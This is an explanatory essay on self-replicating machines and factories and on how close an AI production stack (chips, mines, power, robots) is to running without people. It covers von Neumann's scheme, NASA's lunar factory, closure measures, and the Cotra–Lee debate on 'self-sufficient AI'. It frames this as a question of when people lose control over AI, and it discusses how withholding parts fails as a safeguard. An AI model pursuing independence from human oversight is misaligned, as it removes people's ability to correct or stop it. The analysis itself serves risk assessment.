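# Self-replicating robots, automated mines and power plants, and human control: how to assess the prospect and the risk

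## What it means for machines to copy themselves and to do without people

An AI system is a program running on chips, usually in a data centre. It stops when the electricity does, and more slowly when nobody replaces burnt-out chips or repairs a failed cooling pump. People now supply the power, chips and repairs, and they depend on others who dig ore, refine silicon, drive trucks and build the tools that chip plants use. Together, the mines, materials, chip plants, data centres, power plants, robots and transport make up the AI production stack.

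Since the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers have asked whether machines could do this kind of work by themselves, including making more machines. A self-replicating system is a set of machines that together can make another such set; no single machine needs to be able to copy itself. The idea began as a logic puzzle and later led to proposals for factories on beaches and on the Moon. It now comes up in discussions of AI because an industry that could reproduce itself with robots in every job would leave AI systems with no practical need for people. Whether that could happen soon depends mostly on ore, motors, power lines and repair work. "Copying itself" and "doing without people" can each refer to several quite different achievements, and people often treat evidence for an easy one as evidence for a hard one.

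### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the late 1940s. He lectured on it at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and after his death Arthur Burks edited the lectures as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things make others like themselves, and through evolution they have even produced descendants more complicated than they were. A machine tool, however, is more complicated than anything it makes. To build another machine, it would seem to need a complete description of that machine plus the rules for assembling it, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists a related objection, that a machine carrying a description of itself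 must also carry a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's answer starts with an imaginary machine floating in a large container, among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts come in about a dozen simple kinds, such as girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut, and elements that pass signals. Any machine X built from them has a written description, φ(X), which he pictured as a long chain of girders where a side piece stands for a one and a gap for a zero. He then needed three devices.

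1. A constructor, A. Given φ(X), it collects loose parts and builds X, using up the description as it goes.
2. A copier, B. Given φ(X), it produces two copies of the description. It builds nothing else.
3. A controller, C. It sets B going first, so that there are two descriptions. It then has A build X from one of them. Finally it fastens the other description to the new X and cuts the pair loose.

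For any machine X, then, the output is X with its own description, φ(X), attached. X can be the combination A + B + C itself. Given φ(A + B + C), A + B + C builds another A + B + C and attaches a copy of φ(A + B + C), and so reproduces itself.

(Burks followed the count of descriptions and found a small catch. B turns one description into two, A uses up one, and the offspring takes the other, which leaves the parent with none. If B makes three copies, parent and offspring can both go on reproducing.)

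The endless regress disappears because the system uses the same description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it, much as a typist can copy a page in a language she can't read. So the description never has to contain a description of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, treats this double use as central to the design. Von Neumann specified A and B before he chose any particular X, and he specified C in terms that fit every X, so the argument isn't circular, although it looks it.

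Two features of the scheme carry over to factories. First, the three devices can reproduce only in combination, and C cannot build anything itself. Second, the description can include a further machine, D, such as a solar panel or a truck, which has no role in reproduction but is built with every copy of the system. A random error in the part of the description that covers D is passed on without preventing reproduction, so D can change over generations. An error in the part that covers A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

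Von Neumann's work refuted the claim that machine reproduction is impossible in principle. His floating-parts version was informal, but he also gave a rigorous version on a grid of squares, in which each square takes one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. The grid version was enormous for its time, with one machine and its description filling roughly 200,000 squares, according to *From Idea to Reality*. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until the one that Pesavento (1995) described in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

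Von Neumann's proof did not address cost or materials, as he acknowledged. He told his audience that by assuming ready-made parts he had thrown out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. He also postponed the question of fuel and energy, and his machine cannot repair itself. The difficulty of self-replication depends on how much work has already gone into the parts. If they are complete enough, the task becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a second robot that is complete except for the fuse. Von Neumann's proof is a theorem about organisation and would hold even if each copy cost a trillion dollars and took a century to finish, so it does not show that robot factories are close.

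### From the stock room to the seashore

In *Artificial Living Plants*, the American mathematician Edward Moore (1956) proposed a self-copying machine that would need no stock room of parts. It would sit on a seashore and draw its materials from nature: nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from seawater, and silicon from the sand. It would run on sunlight, build copies of itself, and eventually be harvested like a crop, for example for its magnesium. Since von Neumann had already worked out the logic, Moore expected the worst difficulties to be in chemistry. The machine would have to make electrical conductors, insulators, magnetic materials and a lining for a smelter, all from the air, seawater and sand. He therefore advised designers to keep the list of materials short, even if that meant using inefficient processes. The machine should also be small, or at least very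 thin, because the energy it needs for a copy grows with its mass, while the sunlight it catches grows only with its area.

Moore also proposed comparing designs by their doubling time, which is how long a population of machines takes to double after allowing for breakdowns. Six months or a year would be a great success. If the machines doubled no faster than money does at compound interest, they would be a poor investment. With a doubling time of one year, a single machine would have more than a billion descendants after thirty years, and Moore saw that this would call for international controls on where the machines could replicate. He thought that development would take five to ten years and cost $50–70 million in the best case, but seventy years later no such plant exists.

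A year after Moore's article, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse asked what the simplest workshop was that could grow into a complete industrial plant, and called it the technical germ-cell. NASA's 1980 summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, developed the same idea with a factory that would start as 100 tons of machinery on the Moon and enlarge itself using lunar soil. The self-reproducing system had grown from a single machine among spare parts to a works with furnaces, a power supply and repair shops, which brought back most of the difficulty that von Neumann had set aside.

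### A program, a robot and an industry

A program can copy itself onto other computers, as computer viruses have done for decades. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, take viruses as proof that an artificial system can hold and carry out all the instructions for its own reproduction. But each copy is only new data on a computer that people built and supply with power. A power cut at a data centre would stop every copy running there, whether there was one or a thousand. Copying may well make a program harder to delete, which is serious in itself, but the program still depends on electricians and chip makers as much as before.

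A robot can also build another robot from parts that people supply. In 1958 Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor in New York, published a description of a working version made from a model railway. Two kinds of specially equipped car ran round an oval track. One kind stored the instructions, and the other could sense passing cars and switch the points. When Jacobson placed one linked pair on a siding, the pair picked out a car of each kind from the traffic and steered them into the next siding, where they formed a second pair. Jacobson admitted that nearly all the complexity was in the cars and very little in the way they came together, which is the reverse of how living things are built.

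Humanoid robots assembling humanoid robots on a factory line would be a far greater feat of engineering than Jacobson's railway, but like the railway they would only be assembling supplied parts, as long as their motors, gearboxes and chips came from suppliers. Freitas and Gilbreath set out a series of milestones for self-replication. The first is a system that duplicates itself when people supply finished parts and subassemblies. Next comes one that also makes some useful product, then one that needs only feedstock, and then one that needs only raw materials. A film of robots building robots is nearly always evidence of only the first milestone, which can be checked by finding out where the motors came from.

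An industry that reproduces itself is another case, and in one sense it already exists. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a growing, self-replicating "organism" of people and machines. Freitas and Merkle quote a writer named Friedman, who remarked that the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more of their own kind, since there is nowhere else they could have come from. Some critics object that this proves little, because such an economy includes people and would die out if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle answer that an economy that produces its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

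That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means a system can be fully self-replicating and still depend on people for every decision and much of the physical work. American factories show that materials and energy can go round the whole loop, from ore to machine to new factory, but they rely on human workers to do it. People become unnecessary only when an entire industry reproduces itself and machines also do the jobs that people do in it. The NASA team saw this as the last step in automation, with computers taking over from the top managers and robots taking over the remaining physical tasks. They thought it highly unlikely in the near term on Earth, partly because some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected and partly because people might want to keep some of the work.

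### Closure and the seed

Closure is the share of a self-replicating system's needs that the system produces itself. It can be measured by mass, number of parts, energy or information. Freitas and Merkle break it into three requirements: the system must handle matter in every way needed to build itself, generate enough energy in the right forms, and control every process. The NASA team asked instead whether the system can make every kind of part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. Each of these can fail alone. A factory that can cut every kind of gear it uses, but makes 1,000 a year when it needs 5,000, has closure in kind but not in quantity. If its machines last five years and it takes eight years to replace them, it fails on speed and will shrink, even if it can make every part.

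Full closure doesn't mean isolation. The system still takes in ore and sunlight; what matters is that no outsider has to deliver them.

A closure figure can mislead through the unit it uses or through what it covers. A 100 kg robot containing 50 g of bought-in chips would have a closure of 99.95 per cent by mass, yet it couldn't work without the chips. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in ore from Ford's mines, coal from Ford's fields and rubber from Ford's plantations, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making cars. But to call the complex self-replicating, one would need to know whether it could also make its own rolling mills, presses and machine tools, because only closure for the machinery behind a product bears on replication.

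The seed is the first set of machines from which the system grows. On the Moon it would be an identifiable object, delivered by rocket, with a known weight and landing date. On Earth there would probably be no such object. Freitas and Gilbreath expected the early history of replicating systems on Earth to be the history of industrial automation, in which each generation of automated factories makes the next one cheaper. If they were right, the seed is the existing economy, with people gradually replaced by machines, and it will have no specific start date.

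### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress with a focus on whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed a milestone based on whether AI can do without people. She was tired of arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived. Her milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population", or "self-sufficient AI", meaning a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, industry and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves until they hit hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years.

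The definition depends on which machines are in place as well as on what they can do. Suppose AI systems could build and maintain power stations by operating robots, but people still do that work. If the people then died, the AI systems might not build enough robots before the grid failed. In that case they would not meet the definition despite having had the ability, though Cotra allows that they might improvise. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar test in 2025 as a definition of artificial general intelligence. Cotra says her version differs from his in the role of deployment.

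Cotra sees an advantage in combining two questions that others might prefer to separate: how clever the machines are and how quickly businesses buy them. She expects AI companies, chip plants and the makers of chip-making equipment to automate themselves as fast as they can once the technology allows. She doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks will delay this by more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies can take over slow parts of the supply chain themselves. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about what will happen, and she wants the forecast to show that disagreement.

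Her case is persuasive for chip design and data centres. It's weaker for mines and power plants, which the stack also needs, because owners keep equipment there for decades and regulators license the sites. Whichever way that argument goes, including deployment has another merit, because an inspector can count the robots at a substation, while people have to infer capability from tests.

Cotra distinguishes three increasingly hard tasks for an AI population without people. To survive, it must keep its present hardware running, which would mean robots repairing the power system, the buildings and eventually everything else. To reproduce, it might at first rely on software improvements alone to run more copies on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, put up buildings and find new power. To grow many times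 over, it would need new science as well as competent upkeep, because it would have to find substitutes for fuels and materials as they became scarce, cope with the heat and pollution of its own industry, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Surviving differs less from reproducing the longer machines must run without people. A data centre with a repair robot and a warehouse of spares might last for months. But over thirty years nearly every chip, transformer and bearing in it will need replacing, so survival requires the same quartz mines and chip plants as making copies. A claim that a facility "could run without people" therefore means very little unless it includes a time period.

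### Three thresholds at one mine

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no test for the whole stack. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra later set out a scale of three thresholds for a single sector. They are based on imagining how output would change if either the people or the machines were removed.

Machines reach adequacy when they can produce something without people, however little. By her account, no major sector has ever reached it. In farming, for example, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and harvesters, but they would fall by 100 per cent without people, because the machines would sit idle. (The two losses needn't add up to 100 per cent, since people and machines make each other more productive.) Machines reach parity when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would. They reach supremacy when removing the people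 would raise output. This has already happened in chess, where a human partner can at best defer to the computer on every move, but still needs food.

The numbers below are invented and describe one open-pit mine. "Machines" here means the robots and AI systems that work without an operator. Removing them leaves the people with their ordinary trucks and diggers.

| Stage of the mine | Output with both (tonnes a day) | Without people | Without the autonomous machines |
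|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 10,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Adequacy | 10,000 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Parity | 12,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Supremacy | 15,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 |

In the parity row, the mine would produce 5,000 tonnes less without the people and 6,000 tonnes less without the machines, so people still contribute a great deal. In the supremacy row, having people there reduces output by 1,000 tonnes a day, perhaps because the trucks have to slow down around them.

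The result depends on which machines the thought experiment removes. If it removed all of them, including ordinary trucks, people with picks and shovels might dig 50 tonnes. The mine in the adequacy row would then already have passed parity, since the 500 tonnes it produces without people is more than the 50 tonnes people would dig without machines. In heavily mechanised work, parity on this reading comes almost as soon as adequacy does, so two assessors can disagree by years about when a mine reaches parity even if they agree on all the facts about it.

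The table also overstates how well the mine would manage without people, because it covers a mine that still receives explosives, tyres, electricity and spare parts from suppliers who employ people. A mine can reach supremacy and still stop within weeks if the tyre factory stops. Cotra therefore applies the same thresholds to AI production as a whole, including chips, the plants that make them, the makers of the plants' equipment, and power stations. If any indispensable part of that chain produces nothing without people, everything that depends on it eventually stops too.

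Adequacy across the whole stack would nearly be enough for AI to be self-sufficient, even without parity or supremacy, provided that machines alone could replace equipment at least as fast as it wore out and have some capacity left over to make more. So people could still be very valuable to the economy, and earn good wages, when AI systems could already survive without them. It may be hard to tell when that time has come. Businesses don't hand work over to machines as soon as the machines can barely do it, so adequacy is likely to arrive without a demonstration. Cotra also expects a period when robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

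### What an assessor has to ask

The order matters, because each answer limits what the next can be.

1. What exactly is copying itself: a program, a robot or an industry? If it is a robot, who makes its motors and chips?
2. What does the system still get from outside? The count should cover kinds of parts first, then quantities, then speed, and it should cover the machinery that makes the product as well as the product.
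3. Which jobs do people still do in the mines, power plants, factories and repair shops that the stack relies on, and how long would output last if they all left?
4. Could machines do those jobs now, and how many such machines are on site?
5. Would the machines build replacements faster than the old ones wore out, and if so, what would the doubling time be?
6. Given those answers, when could the whole stack keep going without people, and how wide is the range of plausible dates?
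7. What hold over AI systems would people lose at that point, who would control the mines, energy and land, and which safeguards would have to be working beforehand?

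## Counting what the machines cannot make for themselves

The share of a self-replicating system that still comes from outside can be "almost nothing" or "half of it", depending on the unit used to count it. In an invented example, a factory makes robots that each weigh 100 kg and contain 1,000 kinds of part. It produces the metalwork and motors itself and buys everything else.

| Parts of the robot | Mass (kg) | Kinds of part | Cost ($) | Maker |
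|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, covers, screws | 60 | 200 | 3,000 | The factory |
| Motors, gearboxes, wiring | 35 | 300 | 17,000 | The factory |
| Bearings, cameras, touch sensors | 4 | 150 | 6,000 | Suppliers |
| Chips and circuit boards | 1 | 350 | 4,000 | Suppliers |

The factory's closure is 95 per cent by mass, 67 per cent by cost and 50 per cent by kinds of part, but zero for chips. All of these figures are correct, and a company describing its own factory will probably cite the figure by mass.

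Space engineers naturally measure by mass, because every kilogram from Earth has to go up on a rocket. On Earth, mass is the least informative of the four measures, since one van could carry the chips and boards for a thousand of these robots. Counting kinds of part is a better guide to how much work remains, because each new kind may need a new process and new tools. Cost falls somewhere between the two, because it reflects scarcity and skill but also patents and profit margins.

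The NASA team also used the Tukey Ratio, which Freitas and Gilbreath define as the mass that outsiders supply divided by the total mass of inputs that replication needs. It is 5 per cent for the invented robot and would be zero for a system with full closure. This ratio is usually more useful than the closure percentage, because going from 98 to 99 per cent closure halves what the system has to import.

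A count of parts does not include the information a factory needs from outside. Freitas and Gilbreath allowed for a version of their lunar factory in which workers on Earth controlled the machines directly. Such a factory could copy every part of itself and still depend on people for each movement. Automation can also cut labour by nearly nine-tenths and still need people on every shift. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a computer-run machining system from the 1970s at the Ingersoll-Rand Company, with six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it on each twelve-hour shift, whereas manual work would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators.

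### Following each part back to its tools

*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that, for full closure, a factory must make all its own parts and all the tools needed to make them. Designers therefore have to list the parts, find one that the factory can't make, and add a machine that makes it. The new machine has parts of its own, some of which the factory can't make either, so the list grows and the designers repeat the process.

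The parts list stays finite only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. Otherwise the list grows without limit and the system can never close. Suppose the design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and, in every round, each newly listed kind requires an average of *m* more. The final list then has 1,000 / (1 − *m*) entries, which is 2,000 when *m* is 0.5, 10,000 when it is 0.9, and 100,000 when it is 0.99. A designer can keep *m* low by reusing the same bolt, motor and lathe everywhere, which is why the NASA team wanted a small set of standard parts.

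Freitas and Gilbreath report an argument by Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro that the list must always end. They imagined taking every existing machine apart. The number of parts would be finite, and since one machine can make many kinds of part, it would take even fewer machines to make them all. This is right, as human industry proves, but a finite set of machines could still be anything from a workshop to the whole world economy.

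### Digging for the last one per cent

The part of the problem that the NASA team did calculate concerns chemical elements. They asked how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For any one element the answer is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the process manages to extract. If the factory takes all its elements from the same soil in sequence, the element with the highest R decides how much it must dig. If it digs less, it gets a proportionate amount of that element and has to import the rest.

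For example, a hypothetical machine might be 70 per cent iron, 29 per cent aluminium and 1 per cent copper. The study's figures for the soil of the lunar plains are 13.2 per cent iron, 6.8 per cent aluminium and 14.4 parts per million copper, and the team assumed that the factory would extract 93 per cent of each element. R is therefore 5.7 for iron, 4.6 for aluminium and 747 for copper. About 6 kg of soil per kilogram of machine would give 99 per cent closure, but supplying all the copper as well would raise the requirement to 747 kg.

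The team's own results show the same pattern. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s needs 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of factory to reach full closure. A shorter list of 28 elements reduces this to 1,631 kg, and the 18 elements of the team's own design reduce it to 45 kg. But all three factories pass 90 per cent closure at between 2 and 14 kg. The team concluded that a designer should either import the last 5 to 10 per cent or avoid rare elements from the start.

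These calculations cover only the supply of elements, not the work of turning them into parts. For simplicity, the team assumed the same extraction rate for every element. A "materials closure" of 100 per cent therefore means only that the ingredients are available. A beach, for example, has enough silicon for a chip plant, but the silicon still has to be refined and made into chips.

### Designs on paper

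In the NASA design, robots strip-mine a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which extracts metals and other elements using hydrofluoric acid and other processes. Casting machines and lasers shape these into parts, and assembly robots build machines from the parts. A roof of solar cells supplies the power. The waste soil goes back into the inner edge of the pit, where paving robots can build over it, so the factory spreads outward from an initial diameter of 120 metres.

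The original supports much less than the claim often cited from it, that a 100-tonne factory could copy itself in a year with 90 to 96 per cent closure. Freitas and Gilbreath call the 100 tonnes a trial value. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, it fell between earlier estimates for other designs, and a former head of NASA had been using it in speeches. When the team added up the subsystems, they got a mass of 63 to 146 tonnes and a power requirement of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The sum also seems to leave out the electronics plant, listed in their table at 3 tonnes, since the other entries reach the total without it.

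The year was also an assumption, because the team sized the machinery to produce 100 tonnes in a working year. Their growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night. The figure of 90 to 96 per cent came from other studies, of space factories that made products but did not replicate. The team called the missing 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", meaning light things that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They thought full closure was possible in principle for their own factory, and described the design as a proof of principle with crude numbers.

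Klaus Lackner, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Wendt, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a desert version of the idea in 1995. Small robots called auxons would run on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks, scrape up topsoil, extract the useful elements from it and build more robots and solar panels. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots would measure 10 to 30 cm and double in number every three to six months. Lackner and Wendt wanted the process to need nothing rare. They avoided the fluorides that aluminium makers use and relied instead on temperatures of up to 2,300 °C, because they expected the system to have enough solar power to waste some.

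Writers disagree about whether the design has closure, meaning that it could copy itself without material from outside. Bass wrote in *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article about the two physicists, that they had outlined such a system. Freitas and Merkle found no attempt to show this. The chemistry does recycle its own ingredients, but Lackner and Wendt never listed what the robots, furnaces, sensors or chip-making plant would consist of. Freitas and Merkle have the better case. The process separates ten common elements, but not boron or phosphorus, and makers of solar cells and chips normally add traces of both to silicon. The amounts are tiny, so leaving them out would barely reduce closure measured by mass, but a colony without a substitute for them would have trouble making its own power supply.

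The auxons also show how the choice of unit can make a design look smaller than it is. In a comparison of replicators, Freitas and Merkle list the auxons at about 20 kg. That can only be the mass of one robot, which can't reproduce alone. The colony in Bass's article starts at the size of a football field, with tracks and ovens. Developing it would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion, a hundredfold range that suggests the design work was at an early stage.

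*Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a 2013 paper by Philip Metzger and colleagues, describes a more gradual approach. Its lunar industry starts well short of full closure, with people on Earth operating the equipment remotely. Each generation of machines then makes a larger share of the next, until the industry needs nothing from Earth and runs itself. In the paper's simple model, 12 tonnes of cargo landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes of cargo, the industry reaches as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots, which is roughly 250 times the equipment from about three and a half times the cargo. Because the growth is exponential, modest changes in the assumed manufacturing speed outweigh everything else, which is a reason not to rely on either result.

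If closure is raised in stages, work can start before the machines can make their own chips, because Earth can at first supply microelectronics and other light "vitamin parts."

A more recent lunar design, *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024), treats closure as a rule that the designer must follow from the start. It begins with a list of materials available on the Moon, then adds the processes that purify them, and ends with components that a 3D printer can make from the purified materials.

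### What laboratories have built

As with Jacobson's model railway, assessing any machine that copies itself means asking what people supplied to it. *FYI*, a forum post by a member of the 1980 NASA team, describes the possible inputs as a scale from a hot plasma of all 92 natural elements to ready-made motors, gearboxes and chips.

The best-known laboratory machines are all near the easy end. In 2005, Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University built robots from cubes about 10 cm across. A stack of four cubes could assemble another stack of four in a few minutes, but the researchers supplied the cubes, each with its motor and electronics already inside. Researchers at MIT have developed small robots that assemble lattice blocks into structures, with the aim of making more robots from the same kind of block. In the "robot metabolism" work of 2025, bar-shaped robots with magnetic ends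 joined together and grew by taking in more bars, but people had made every bar, complete with motors and a battery.

The RepRap 3D printer, from a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, makes parts from plastic feedstock, which the cubes did not do. Early versions could print roughly half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. A person still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the new printer. A printer that could also assemble itself, as the cubes did, would still need someone to buy its chips.

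### When imports set the pace

If a seed has mass M and closure *c* by mass, each copy needs (1 − *c*)M from outside. A 100-tonne seed with 96 per cent closure needs 4 tonnes per copy, so a supply of 40 tonnes a year allows at most ten copies a year, however many factories there are. The table assumes that every factory could otherwise copy itself once a year, that none wears out, and that nobody stores unused imports.

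| Year | Factories with unlimited imports | Imports they would need that year (tonnes) | Factories with 40 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 26 |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | 36 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 76 |

For the first four years the limit makes no difference, and an observer would see steady doubling. Growth then becomes linear, and eventually stops as factories wear out. If each factory lasts 20 years and its replacement needs the same 4 tonnes, building ten a year can sustain at most 200 factories.

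Whoever controls the supply then controls the growth, though stockpiling weakens that control. In the first four years the factories use only 60 of the 160 tonnes delivered. Storing the other 100 tonnes would allow 25 more factories, bringing the total in year ten to 101 instead of 76. Higher closure weakens the control much more. At 99 per cent, each copy needs 1 tonne, so the same supply allows 40 copies a year. Withholding parts works as a safeguard only if no one else can supply them and the machines cannot be redesigned to do without them.

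### Why chips are the hardest part to close

A determined designer could get around the difficulty of making many vitamin parts, for example by using larger bearings or coarser gears. Chips are harder, partly because their materials must be so pure. The silicon in a chip can contain no more than about one foreign atom in a billion, and the gases, acids and water that touch it need similar care. Each of those supplies has its own purification plant, with its own filters, pumps and instruments.

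A chip plant also needs lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the silicon wafer. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. One such machine has more than 100,000 parts and weighs well over 100 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed, and it does only one job in a plant that needs many other kinds of equipment. ASML buys from thousands of suppliers, who have suppliers themselves. Adding this machine to the parts list would fill one gap but add tens of thousands of other parts that the system cannot make.

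A self-replicating system could use older chips, which take simpler machines to make and are good enough to run a motor or a furnace. A digger might work with no chips at all. But AI systems need chips in very large numbers, so chips are the essential thing an AI production stack has to reproduce. An AI population that fell back on older chips would need far more of them, and far more electricity, for the same amount of computing. It is more useful to ask whether it could survive on older chips than whether it could copy today's best chip plant.

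### The chip plant with nobody in it

Even with all the equipment in place, somebody has to know how to run it. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree about how serious this problem is. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. He thinks restarting the plants could well take decades because so much of the knowledge is tacit. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault.

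Ajeya Cotra has two replies. One is that companies will already have trained AI systems on these tasks, by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because automating them is profitable. The other is that AI systems may become good enough at learning in general to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by experiment.

Lee doubts that companies would have much profit motive to automate chip plants fully. Removing the staff would save some salaries but might not make a plant run much faster, and he suspects that most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more plants, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, adds that efforts to bring chip-making to America keep running short of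 trained people. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable, but he is unsure whether the industry lacks labor that robots could supply or expertise that nobody has written down. He says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

The thought experiment is harsher than what is likely to happen, because the staff would be there while the AI systems learned and could correct them. That favours Cotra's first reply, at least for the big plants. The reply is much weaker for a small firm that makes one kind of valve or one chemical, where automation would earn little and nobody may bother to record what the workers know. Collier raised this point about upstream suppliers, and Cotra answered by pointing to general-purpose robots. So for a large part of the supply chain, her case depends on her second reply, fast learning by trial.

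Trials in a chip plant are slow, however clever the learner is. An advanced wafer takes around three months to process, so a mistake in an early step may not show up until the end. Engineers shorten this by testing a few steps at a time, and an AI could run many tests in parallel. Meanwhile, the chips that the AI systems run on would be failing. If we assume that a tenth of the working chips fail each year, 59 per cent would still work after five years and 12 per cent after twenty. The AI systems could survive a restart that took five years, but they might not survive one that took the decades Lee has in mind unless they had a large stock of spares.

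### How small could a complete industry be?

Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and later estimates don't settle it. The world economy is large enough, which gives an upper limit. The forum post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a 50 kg "Autofac" that would fit in a cubic metre. Its author started from an ordinary machine shop of 6,250 kg in 125 cubic metres, replaced the machinist with a robot, and scaled everything down. The figures correspond to shrinking each dimension to one-fifth.

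Equipment doesn't scale down so easily. The NASA team found that an acid plant for processing lunar soil stops scaling down in proportion below about a tonne, which is twenty times the mass of the Autofac. A machine shop of any size also doesn't smelt its own steel or make its own chips, so the Autofac estimate covers only one workshop within an industry.

Estimates for human settlements are just as far apart. Jean-Marc Salotti, a French engineer, calculated in 2020 that 110 people might be enough to survive on Mars, while Elon Musk has long talked of a million for a self-sustaining city. The two figures describe different kinds of settlement, since 110 people could perhaps keep themselves alive with simple tools but could hardly run a chip industry. A real estimate would require a list of parts and the machines that make them, and neither figure is based on one.

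The nearest thing to an estimate for the AI production stack is a guess at how many workers it needs. In their discussion, Cotra and Lee agreed that sustaining today's AI systems probably takes tens of millions of workers, but they disagreed about how far robots could reduce that number. Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly everything, with only thousands of people doing odd jobs. Lee thinks far more people would be needed, though he couldn't say whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole stack and count. Input-output tables, in which economists record what each industry buys from the others, would be a place to start.

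Lee gives the higher number because, even if a robot does 99 per cent of a job, the remaining 1 per cent comes up in thousands of places, and a person has to be within reach of each one. If the stack needs something from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

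## Checking how far mines run without people

Lee used a mine in Chile as his example, and Spence, a copper mine in the country's northern desert, is a good test of his claim. In April 2024 its owner, the mining company BHP, announced that Spence had reached "full autonomy", meaning that 33 haul trucks and five drilling rigs now worked with nobody on board (BHP 2024). Hauling and drilling are two of about nine steps from exploring for ore to producing metal. For each step, an assessor has to separate what machines do alone, what people do remotely, and what still requires people on site.

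### From looking for ore to having metal

Exploration comes first. Software can search survey data for promising ground, and aircraft or drones can collect much of that data. But a crew usually has to take a rig to the site and drill rock samples to prove that the ore is there.

Once a mine is open, drills make the holes for explosives. In Caterpillar's account of a project by the Australian contractor Thiess, the operator at first stayed in the cab while some functions ran automatically, then moved to a remote station, and later took on a second rig and a third. A rig steered from an office still needs its own operator, whereas one person who supervises three rigs does the work of three operators. Remote control is easy to mistake for autonomy because the cab is empty in both cases, but a remote-controlled rig stops as soon as its operator leaves.

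At most mines, blasting still needs a crew on the ground to load the holes, connect the detonators and check for charges that failed to go off. In *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, Evans groups blasting with drilling and maintenance as work that is less predictable than haulage and so harder to automate.

Loading is less automated than hauling. When a BBC reporter visited Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine in Western Australia (*Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*), the company was still waiting for manufacturers to develop excavators and loaders that work without operators. Company announcements can make loading seem more automated. BHP's (2022) plan for the nearby South Flank mine listed about 180 excavators, bulldozers and other vehicles alongside the trucks it was converting for autonomous operation. Presumably most of them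 got only the positioning equipment that lets driverless trucks keep clear of them. The BBC reporter's car carried this equipment too. Underground, operators often drive loaders by remote control, and the trade site Mining Technology reported in 2024 that more than 1,000 remote-controlled or autonomous trucks and loaders were probably working in underground mines.

Hauling has gone furthest, because trucks repeat the same routes on private roads. Greater Nammuldi has more than 50 driverless trucks, and one controller in Perth, 1,500 km away, looks after about 25 of them. If a rock falls off one truck, the next truck detects it and stops, but it can't move the rock. The reporter saw rough road bring a couple of trucks to a halt, and wet roads have made others lose their grip. Rio Tinto's ore trains have no drivers either. The Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world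 first in rail technology* describes trains 2.4 km long running between 16 mines and two ports. When one of these trains ran into the back of another that had broken down, workers had been at the front of the stationary train repairing it. (They got clear in time.)

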